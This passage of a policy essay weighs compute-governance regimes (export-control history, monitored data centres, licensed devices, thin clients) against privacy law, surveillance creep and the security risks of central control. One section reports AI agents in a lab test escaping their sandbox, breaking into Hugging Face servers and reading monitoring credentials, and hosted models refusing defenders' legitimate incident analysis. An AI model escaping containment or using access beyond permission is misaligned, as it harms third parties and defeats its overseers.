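- decide whether each user was acceptable, and change passwords at unpredictable times;
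- inspect programs as necessary, and remove any that broke the conditions of the licence;
- review the usage logs and keep them for at least two years.

US officials could inspect the site at short notice and analyse any software on the machine. The plan also prohibited remote "computational access", the ability to create, load or execute a program, unless the bureau had authorised it. Entering a transaction in an approved banking program didn't count as computational access. Someone who sends questions to a hosted AI model is in much the same position as the bank's customer, at least until the model starts writing and running programs for them.

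Officials also worried about users inside the United States. A record released by the CIA lists options for university and private supercomputers, from completely excluding nationals of countries under the Western technology embargo to giving them indirect access monitored by the machines' managers.

#### What they cost, and why the government relaxed them

Guards, log reviews and years of negotiation cost money. In making the official case for relaxing the controls, a 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments asserted that the cost of keeping computers from reaching countries of concern was no longer tolerable. But the study did not try to calculate that cost, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

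Johnston argues that the safeguards worked reasonably well in the early years because supercomputers were large and few, and needed prolonged help from the manufacturer. Then companies learned to build fast machines from ordinary microprocessors. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) pointed out that factories made the microprocessors in volumes of 100,000 or more, and that hundreds could fit in a suitcase. Desktop computers of the 1990s could match the supercomputers of the 1980s.

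The controls were also loosened for political reasons. The Cold War had ended, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer from 195 million to 2 billion theoretical operations a second. From January 1996, civilian buyers, even in Russia and China, could get computers of up to 7 billion operations a second without a licence. Computers below that speed also no longer needed a security plan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

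The GAO found no empirical evidence in the Stanford study that the machines had become uncontrollable, and concluded that Russia and China could not readily get computers faster than 2,000 million operations a second from other countries without restrictions. After the change, Russia's nuclear weapons programme illegally obtained 17 American computers. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring officials to visit exported machines in such countries. But the visits established only where a computer was, not what it was running, and China had refused to allow some of them. A later GAO report, *Export Controls*, counted 286 exports that officials had yet to verify, nearly two-thirds of them involving China.

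Even a willing buyer could be hard to supervise. When US agencies considered selling a Cray and several smaller computers to Israeli universities, one official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Energy Department voted for the Cray and against the smaller machines because it thought scientists who wanted to work on atomic bombs would be less likely to be caught on their own small computers. In 1998 the department concluded that a new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, and that personal computers were adequate for designing them.

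## Surveillance, legal rights and abuse of the controls

Records that help an inspector catch a forbidden training run also describe people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about her depression, then drafts a complaint about her hospital on her own computer and deletes it without sending it. The degree of control determines what an authority could find out about her.

| Degree of control | What an authority could obtain about the nurse |
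|---|---|
| Hosted-only access | Her account details and her conversations with the model, for as long as the provider keeps them |
| Monitored data centres | Nothing directly, because only large renters of chips appear in the records |
| Licensed devices | Which approved programs her computer runs, when it is on, and roughly where it is |
| Thin clients | Everything she writes, opens or runs, perhaps including the complaint she deleted |

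Of the three controls, monitoring data centres reveals the least about an ordinary user, though it would reveal more about the customers it covers. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the US Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have had cloud companies report certain foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

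The nurse chose a hosted chatbot, so the conversation about depression is already on a company's server. A hosted-only rule for the few most capable models would change little for her, because she could still move such conversations to a weaker model on her own machine. A rule that also covered weaker models would take away that choice.

A licensed computer that renewed its permission every night would leave a dated record of its internet address each time. The list of programs could also be sensitive if it included an app for a particular illness or religion. Confidential computing could hide a thin-client user's files from the operator, but it would also hide forbidden programs.

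### Lisa Lu's constitutional argument

Lisa Lu wrote *Compute Monitoring* as a law student at Stanford, and the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology published it in autumn 2025. It is an argument about how US courts should treat orders to monitor cloud customers.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search something private. The amendment restricts only the government, so if Amazon looked through a customer's files for its own reasons and reported what it found, the customer would have no Fourth Amendment claim against Amazon. Lu therefore first asks when a cloud provider becomes an agent of the government.

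Most court cases on whether an online company has become a government agent have involved images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google had not become a government agent by comparing customers' files with known images, because no statute compelled the comparison. In another case, it was enough for Facebook to state that it had its own business reasons for monitoring. Lu concludes that providers would probably have remained private parties under the 2024 proposal, because it covered only training runs they already knew about. A rule requiring them to search customers' training data might well make them government agents, since the large providers don't do this now.

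Two federal appeals courts have held that if software flags a file and no employee looks at it, an official who opens the file is conducting a new search. Two others disagree. So if only a classifier had flagged a training run, officials in some parts of the country would probably need a warrant to look inside it.

Lu then asks whether the customer can reasonably expect privacy. She compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase, which courts have long treated as a sign that the contents are private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from translation. Lu replies that an encryption key shuts other people out, while anyone can learn a language. She adds that the Supreme Court has since given digital records more protection than comparisons with physical objects would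 suggest.

Usage records get less protection than content. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person had dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business, but distinguished those numbers from what the callers said. Lu thinks courts would treat chip-hours and payment records like the dialled numbers, and encrypted files like the conversation.

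The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthens the part of her argument about content. Police investigating a robbery had obtained phone locations from Google. The court ruled that this was a search, even though Google held the data and the police asked for data covering only a short period. It compared the location records to emails and documents on Google's servers, which users reasonably regard as their own. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) interprets the decision as a two-part test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the user shared them because they wanted the company to see or use them.

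Under that test, the nurse's question about depression has a good claim to protection, and a bill for 2,000 rented chips has almost none. A licence server's list of her programs is harder to classify. She wouldn't have chosen to share it, but a court might find it less revealing than a map of her movements. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the ruling gave people a protected interest in any sensitive information about them that third parties collect, according to the National Constitution Center's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*. He meant this as a criticism, and lower courts may read the decision more narrowly than he did.

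Lu's other argument concerns the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right not to express someone else's message. The government can make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable, so she expects courts to uphold an order to report chip-hours. An order to report whether a customer's model could be used for malicious purposes would be more doubtful, because it requires a judgement.

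An order requiring a company to write decryption tools would be the most legally doubtful. Some courts have treated computer code as speech. Lu argues that forcing a company to write a backdoor after it has promised never to build one would make it express the government's view of privacy instead of its own. A court would then ask whether the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a backdoor into every customer's data would fail that test, since very little of the data concerns dangerous models. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get into a shooter's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question.

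### How a court could reach the opposite result

The weakest step in the argument is treating code as speech. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a backdoor's function is to open files. Lu acknowledges that some scholars think the First Amendment doesn't apply to purely functional software. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 also requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps, and no court has struck down that requirement as compelled speech. But the act is only a partial precedent, because it doesn't require a company to decrypt messages if it lacks the key.

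A government could also make inspection a condition of renting more than, say, 10,000 chips, and tell providers to turn away customers who refuse. It would then not need to order anyone to decrypt anything. The provider would write no code, and the customer would have agreed to the search. Courts disagree about whether accepting a cloud company's standard terms amounts to consent, as Lu shows, but a specific clause in a contract worth millions is much clearer evidence of consent than standard terms that few customers read. The Supreme Court has also allowed inspections without a warrant in a few heavily regulated businesses, including mines and gun dealers, and the government could argue that frontier training belongs in the same category.

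This reading is persuasive for a few hundred companies that rent very large amounts of computing power. It is much weaker for licensed devices and thin clients, because people who need a computer for work, banking and school cannot realistically refuse the terms.

### A European ruling on decryption

In 2017, Russia put the messaging service Telegram on a register of "internet communication organisers", which obliged it to store its users' communications (van ’t Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). The security service then demanded access to some users' encrypted messages. Telegram refused because complying would require a backdoor that criminals might also exploit, and a Moscow court ordered a nationwide block, according to Nexus Security's *The European Court of Human Rights highlights the significance of encryption*. The block never fully worked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took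 the dispute to the European Court of Human Rights.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to respect for private life and correspondence. The court objected to the storage of everyone's communications and to the security service's direct access to them without adequate safeguards. It also rejected the requirement that Telegram decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, because Telegram could not have weakened the encryption for suspects alone.

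The judgment would be a serious obstacle to any European thin-client system that stored everyone's files and let the police browse them. It matters much less for a list of companies that rent 10,000 chips, because the list contains no private correspondence. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* in 2021, the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if there are independent safeguards at every stage. The court also relies on governments to obey its judgments, and the Council of Europe, its parent organisation, had expelled Russia two years before the court ruled for Podchasov.

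### Scanning files on the user's own device

Client-side scanning bypasses encryption by inspecting a file on the user's device before the device encrypts it or after it decrypts it. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to do this to photos that iPhone owners were about to upload to its cloud. The phone would calculate a fingerprint for each photo, which would stay the same if the photo was resized, and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could look at the matching photos and report the owner. A licensed computer that searched for forbidden model files would work in much the same way.

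That October, 14 security researchers objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that the scanner would search every device, whether or not the owner was suspected of a crime. A small change could extend the search from photos being uploaded to the cloud to files that never leave the device. A phone cannot check what a fingerprint on the list represents, so a government could have a political cartoon added without any change to the software. Criminals could study the scanner on their own phones and alter their images to avoid a match. Someone could also send a victim harmless-looking pictures that produced false matches. Apple had already paused its plan in September, and it abandoned the plan in 2022.

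The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, answers that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical experts in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that careful design could make client-side scanning safe in many situations. A scanner that reports only matches reveals far less than a person reading the messages. But this answers the complaint about snooping better than the complaint about the list, because the device's owner still has to trust whoever controls the list.

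The European Union has argued over such scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law, widely known as Chat Control, that would have allowed authorities to order it. The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted content, and the member states did too after years of negotiation (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By 1 December 2026 negotiators had provisionally removed encrypted content from the proposal.

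The Parliament and at least nine governments still disagreed about unencrypted messages. The Parliament wants companies to search only for known images, in particular users' messages, and with a judge's approval. The governments want companies to be free to search for new images and for adults grooming children as well. The next round of talks was due on 8 December. A temporary law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It rules out client-side scanning, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

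### Whether watching changes lawful behaviour

The best-known studies compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of US internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the leaks, depending on the comparison, and the earlier growth did not resume. Reading these articles is legal, and presumably few readers were terrorists.

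Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble, and found that searches for the terms rated riskier fell by a few per cent.

Neither study randomly assigned people to hear about the surveillance, so other news may explain part of the change. In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants about government monitoring, then asked all of them whether they would discuss US air strikes on Facebook. Among those who thought most people disagreed with them, the reminder made some less willing to speak. But she measured only what people said they would do, on one topic. Sören Preibusch, then at Microsoft Research, found in 2015 that people's use of privacy tools had hardly changed since the leaks.

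The evidence points to a real but probably modest effect for most people. All of these people could still read and write on a machine they controlled. A mandatory thin client would remove that option, so its effect could be larger.

### Whether monitoring spreads to new purposes

In 2001 the Patriot Act gave US investigators a general power to search a property and tell the owner later. Supporters presented the power as a way to fight terrorism, but the Act did not limit it to terrorism cases. In fiscal year 2013 the federal courts recorded 11,129 requests for these warrants and extensions, of which 51 concerned terrorism and more than 9,000 concerned drugs.

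Singapore's government broke an explicit promise about how it would use contact-tracing data. In 2020 it told residents that it would use data from its TraceTogether system only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data. They had already used this power in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

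Image matching has also spread to new uses. Microsoft helped develop PhotoDNA in 2009 to find child abuse images, and in 2016 several large platforms announced a shared database for finding terrorist propaganda through similar matching.

These cases are famous because the systems' purpose changed. Nobody has followed a representative sample of monitoring systems, so there is no good estimate of how often they are repurposed. The banknote detectors in copiers and image editors have stayed close to their original purpose for more than 20 years, but they recognise only one kind of document, and extending them would take new engineering. A licence server can refuse any program, so its operator could repurpose it by editing a list.

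### The power to switch people off

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The US government objected to the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and to an earlier investigation of American troops in Afghanistan. American companies generally may not provide services to someone under such sanctions, and Khan lost his Microsoft email account.

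Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could have cancelled Khan's address without suspending its services to the court as a whole.

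It remains unclear who decided to turn off the email. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had made the decision, but the company later asked to change the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The court's member states later removed Khan for serious misconduct, in July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Removed* (2026).

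Whoever turned off the account did so because of a US government decision about an official of a court that the United States has never joined. By June 2026 the US had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *ICC bureau says Khan should be fired for inappropriate sexual relationship*. The court has since had to consider how to reduce its reliance on American technology, which Anderson (2026) covers in an interview in *US sanctions*.

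Khan could open an account elsewhere and keep working. If the law allowed only thin clients, and a few American companies ran all the servers, someone in his position could lose every file and have no computer they could legally use instead. The whole government of a country without its own providers would face the same risk.

A provider can also use this power against surveillance. The Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to a unit of the Israeli military after finding that its products were being used to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people who condemn Khan's treatment would approve of that decision, but in both cases the user depended on a company and a legal system they did not control.

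### Testing the safeguards

#### Data limits

Lu recommends restricting reports to objective usage figures and customer details, and accepts that regulators who receive less information will catch less. The safest limit is not to collect the data. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that Google now stores location history on users' phones, so it has none to hand over if police ask. Collecting data and promising to use it for only one purpose is a much weaker protection, as Singapore showed. A thin client's operator can do little to limit what it collects, because it has to store the user's files to provide the service.

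#### Warrants

A warrant helps only if the judge controls what happens after signing it. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 accounts. The police then chose nine for a closer look and had Google identify three, without returning to a judge for either step, according to the National Law Review's *Your Location Data Is Now Your Own* (2026). The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was valid. Warrants also work better for searching one person's files than for a system in which every computer reports to a server each night, because no judge would review each report.

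#### Consent from several parties

Suppose five bodies hold parts of a shutdown key, and any three can use it together. If each has an independent 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure, there is about a 6% chance that at least three will. But five bodies in one country are not independent, because a single emergency law could bind them all. Apple recognised a similar risk in 2021 when it promised to search only for images listed by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions.

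The rule would also have to cover failures to renew. With an online licence, one official could shut down a computer within a week by withholding its next permission, without using the shutdown key.

#### Public logs

A log that nobody can secretly alter could record each shutdown, who ordered it and under what law. An entry for Khan's account might have settled who disconnected him. Publishing names would expose people under investigation, so the operator could publish a cryptographic hash of each order immediately and the full text later. Anyone could then use the hash to check that the order hadn't been rewritten. A log makes abuse easier to discover but doesn't stop it, and it is of little use if the government can keep some orders out.

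#### Appeal

The European Commission's original proposal gave providers and users a right to appeal against scanning orders, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. But court cases can take years. The *Podchasov* judgment came more than six years after Telegram's registration, and the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the police asked for the data. If a computer has a seven-day licence and an appeal takes 60 days, a wrongly accused owner would be unable to use it for at least 53 days. The licence would therefore have to continue during the appeal, except in emergencies, and officials would be tempted to call many cases emergencies.

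#### Expiry dates

Europe's temporary scanning law gives mixed evidence on expiry dates. On 20 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending an earlier version, which expired on 3 April. Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that companies kept scanning anyway. In July more members voted to reject the law's return than to accept it, but rejection needed an absolute majority of 360 votes and got 314, by the count in Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (Mondaq gives different figures). The law therefore returned, and now runs until 2028. The expiry date did give the Parliament enough leverage to exclude client-side scanning from the new version.

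If a licensing law expired and the licence server closed, every licensed computer would stop working, so legislators would be under heavy pressure to renew the law. To avoid this, manufacturers would have to build the chips to run without a licence after a fixed date unless a new law extended the licensing requirement. An owner who could turn the clock forward could then unlock the computer early.

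## Whether central control makes computing more or less secure

Warrants and appeals can restrain a controller who wants to abuse its powers, but they don't stop an intruder from stealing those powers or a fault from shutting down the whole system. Supporters of central control expect a few expert operators to protect people better than people protect themselves. Opponents expect the centre to attract the best attackers and to disrupt everyone who depends on it when it fails. Both sides can support their case with real events, often the same ones.

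### What a central operator does better

A central operator can repair its own servers without waiting for thousands of customers to act. Microsoft sells its Exchange email software both as a program for customers' own servers and as a hosted service called Exchange Online. On 2 March 2021 it published fixes for flaws in the version customers run themselves, which attackers were already exploiting. The hosted service was not affected. Microsoft counted nearly 400,000 Exchange servers at the start of that month, and about 82,000 still lacked the fixes on 12 March. In April the FBI got a court's permission to remove intruders' tools from hundreds of American machines whose owners had not removed them.

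A central operator can keep its logs where an intruder on a user's machine can't erase them, and cancel a stolen password everywhere at once. Thin clients add a smaller benefit because they hold no files for ransomware (a program that scrambles files and demands payment) to attack. This protects the device but not the account, so a criminal who tricks the user into revealing a password can open the same remote desktop from another country.

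### Guarding the weights

Restricting a model to hosted access works only while its weights stay secret, and a developer can guard a few copies better than many. The 2024 RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The levels range from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop a leading state that has made the theft a priority. The study concluded that no developer could yet reach the highest level.

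Developers have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls meant to stop most attackers, but did not claim to be safe from the most capable states. One control limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft because model weights are so large. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a fast connection, but would need 100 days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. Ordinary customers would not notice such a limit on a single server, because 10 gigabytes is enough for about five million short replies.

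A later report from RAND says most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures its lower security levels require, but outsiders have few ways to check this cautious guess. The same report finds that research insights are harder to protect than weights because many people know them. For example, an employee who learns a better training method will still know it after changing jobs.

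### When the authorities have a way in

In 2015, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists published *Keys Under Doormats*, a reply to officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages. Well-designed systems delete each key soon after use, so that someone who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access means keeping a key that opens those messages. It also complicates the system, which creates more places for mistakes, and it makes whoever stores the keys a target for attackers.

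The US government had tried such a system in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and sent a label with each call that let the police recover its key. Two government agencies each held half of the secret needed to unlock a chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could attach a false label, which left the call encrypted but stopped the police from recovering its key. The chip checked labels with a number that had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try enough false labels in under an hour to find one that passed. The chip had failed as a control before anyone had a reason to attack its stores of keys, and the government soon gave up on it.

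For months in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's telephone exchanges in Greece to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing lawful taps, but its supplier had included the underlying wiretapping functions in the exchanges.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions into American phone companies were larger, but are less clear evidence against mandated access. Hackers backed by China breached at least nine carriers, SecurityWeek reports. They reached the wiretap requests that carriers handle under the 1994 law on police access, according to *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington. Such requests could show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI suspects, so the law made the break-in more valuable to the hackers. But they also took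 ordinary call records, and would probably have entered the networks without any wiretap law. In December 2024 the US cybersecurity agency advised officials at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages, the kind that police access rules would weaken.

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also requires carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November, preferring to work with carriers and write narrower rules. The law's requirement that carriers provide access remains in force.

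A licence server for computers wouldn't have to store anyone's messages, but it would hold the key used to sign licences, and a second key would be used to approve software. A thief with both keys could get every computer in the system to accept a malicious program. A thin-client operator would also hold people's files. Monitored data centres would mostly produce lists of large customers and their chip-hours, which are much less useful to a thief.

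### One key, 22 organisations

Online services use a signing key to issue the digital passes that prove who a user is, and anyone who steals the key can issue passes too. In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China began using a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that the key, combined with another flaw, could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

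Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to that procedure. Deciding whether to replace a key gets harder as a service grows. Replacing one that a billion customers depend on could lock them all out, but keeping it gives a thief more time to use it.

The inquiry's findings count against the claim that central operators have better logs. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department's security staff spotted unusual access to the department's email on 15 June. The next day they received several warnings from an alert the department had written itself. The alert relied on a log available only with a more expensive licence. It had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway.

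Revocation worked better. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, eight days after the department's warning, and the hackers almost immediately went back to trying to trick people out of their passwords. If the victims had run their own mail servers, each would have had to find and remove the intruders separately, but the hackers would also have needed a way into each server.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable. When it finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The Board also found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked, which suggests that Microsoft's management was more to blame than central hosting itself. That is reassuring only if customers can move to a more careful provider, and a mandate might prevent them from doing so.

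### One fault, everyone offline

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that protects computers and receives updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already crashed. These were less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the computers could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

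CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but not the updates it sent through a separate, faster channel for responding to new threats. The faulty file came through that faster channel. A licence system would need a similar channel to stop a dangerous program quickly, and that channel would carry the same risk.

Amazon's cloud failed in a different way on 20 October 2025. Amazon was running several copies of a program that maintains the internet address of a database service, so that a failure in one copy would not matter. Two of the copies interfered with each other and left the service in northern Virginia without an address. Amazon fixed the database in just under three hours, but other services depended on it, and some problems lasted about 14 hours.

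Central services may still be more reliable on average. Suppose 10,000 offices each run a server that is down for 20 hours a year at random times, and a single central service that could replace them all would be down for four hours a year.

| | Own servers | One central service |
|---|---|---|
| Hours down per office each year | 20 | 4 |
| Total office-hours lost | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Offices down at a typical moment | About 23 | None |
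| Offices down at the worst moment | Rarely more than 50 | 10,000 |

The central service cuts average downtime by 80%, so it is clearly better if the offices are independent shops. If they are hospitals, the number that close at once also matters, because 23 closed emergency departments can send patients to their neighbours, but 10,000 can't.

The comparison therefore depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of offices down at the same time. If doubling that number doubles the harm, the central service does a fifth as much harm as separate servers. If doubling it quadruples the harm, the central service does about 84 times as much. The two arrangements are equally harmful when doubling the number multiplies the harm by about 2.4.

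The table favours separately owned servers by assuming that they fail at random times, when they sometimes fail together. The computers that crashed in July 2024 belonged to thousands of organisations, but all ran the same security program. Owning the hardware gives little protection against this if everyone depends on the same supplier's updates.

### One site, the only copy

On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries away from the servers. All 709 government systems there stopped. The operators had restored 693 by 14 November, and they restored the last 16 on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. These figures come from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), by the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). None of the systems had a duplicate running at a second site. In March 2024, one agency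 had asked for a recovery site for a top-grade system, but the data centre's operator refused the request until it had settled its policy.

The fire also destroyed the G-Drive, where officials stored their working files. It held about 858 terabytes for 125,000 users and had no backup, a ministry official said in The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The same paper's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* gives a higher figure of 191,000 civil servants, which may include people who had accounts but didn't use them.

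The government had told staff to keep files on the G-Drive instead of their office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. The explanation that the drive was too large to back up is hard to accept, since its 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

Some officials recovered files from temporary copies on their own PCs. One found thousands of files this way, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fire at National Information Resources Service Paralyzes Systems*, while others had to rewrite regulations from scratch. Ministries faxed documents and approved them by hand. Most final reports survived because officials had also filed them in another system.

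A nightly backup would have saved the G-Drive's files, so poor management caused the loss as much as centralisation did. If 125,000 people had kept their own files, many would have had no backup either, and every week a few of them would have lost files. But no single fire could have destroyed everyone's work. Strict thin clients would also have left officials without the temporary copies they used to recover some of their files.

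### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents with reduced safeguards, on virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring.

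OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. It noticed the agents again on 19 July and linked them to the Hugging Face incident the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

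These failures weaken the case for relying on monitored facilities. The company owned the machines, could read what the agents wrote and employed people to watch them. In May it had much of the information it needed, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know what that information meant. An outside monitor measuring power use would have learned even less, because the chips were running models for a permitted test. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, though, so the incident is weak evidence of how well its public products resist misuse.

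Central control did help afterwards. OpenAI stopped the tests, used its records to reconstruct what had happened, and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Nobody could have locked away weights that were already published. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and hosted models refused the work. They turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what usually takes days. Running it on the company's own servers also kept stolen passwords in the records inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". SANS Internet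 Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by security specialists outside both companies, likewise warns defenders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A team would still have to send its attacker's data and its own passwords to another company during an emergency, and would lose the tool if the provider went down.

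Schnapper-Casteras, in his Atlantic Council article, takes the episode as proof that AI risks don't divide neatly between open and closed models. The attacking agents came from a developer whose models are mostly closed, and the defenders used an open model. The episode also supports a narrower argument for letting organisations run capable models themselves. They could still do so under a system of monitored data centres, but a thin-client mandate would forbid it unless defenders were exempt.

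### Reducing the risk, and what it costs in control

An operator can limit the damage when a central system fails, but most ways of doing so weaken central control over users.

| Design choice | What it protects against | What the controller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Send each update to 1% of machines first | A faulty update | Speed, because a dangerous program keeps running elsewhere during the trial |
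| Divide users among ten independent operators | A fault or stolen key that affects everyone | A single view of all activity, and equally strict enforcement |
| Issue licences for 30 days instead of seven | A long outage | Quick revocation, which could now take up to 30 days |
| Let users keep copies of their files | The loss of a site | The ability to inspect or delete every copy |
| Keep no key to users' files | Theft of that key | The ability to read files for the police |
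| Let vetted defenders hold model weights | Refusals and outages during an attack | Secrecy, because thieves have more places to look |

Trial updates would have helped most in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But officials trying to stop a program that was causing a catastrophe would want to skip the trial, and might send an untested order to every computer.

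If the 10,000 offices in the example were split equally among ten independent services, each down for the same four hours, they would lose as many office-hours in total, but each fault would stop 1,000 offices instead of 10,000. If harm grows with the square of the number of offices closed, the split would reduce total harm by about nine-tenths. The services would have to be independent in practice, with different keys and separately tested software. Ten companies that rent servers from the same cloud could still fail together.

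Adding a second site under the same operator barely reduces central control, but it can be expensive. South Korea budgeted 212 billion won for 13 systems that run at two sites at once, and 94 billion won for 121 systems whose data it will copy elsewhere, according to the 국가인공지능전략위원회 plan. That is about 16.3 billion won for each system in the first group and 0.8 billion in the second, where recovery may take up to five days. A country that allowed only thin clients would need to run nearly everything at two sites at once. A second site also doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, because both sites accept it.

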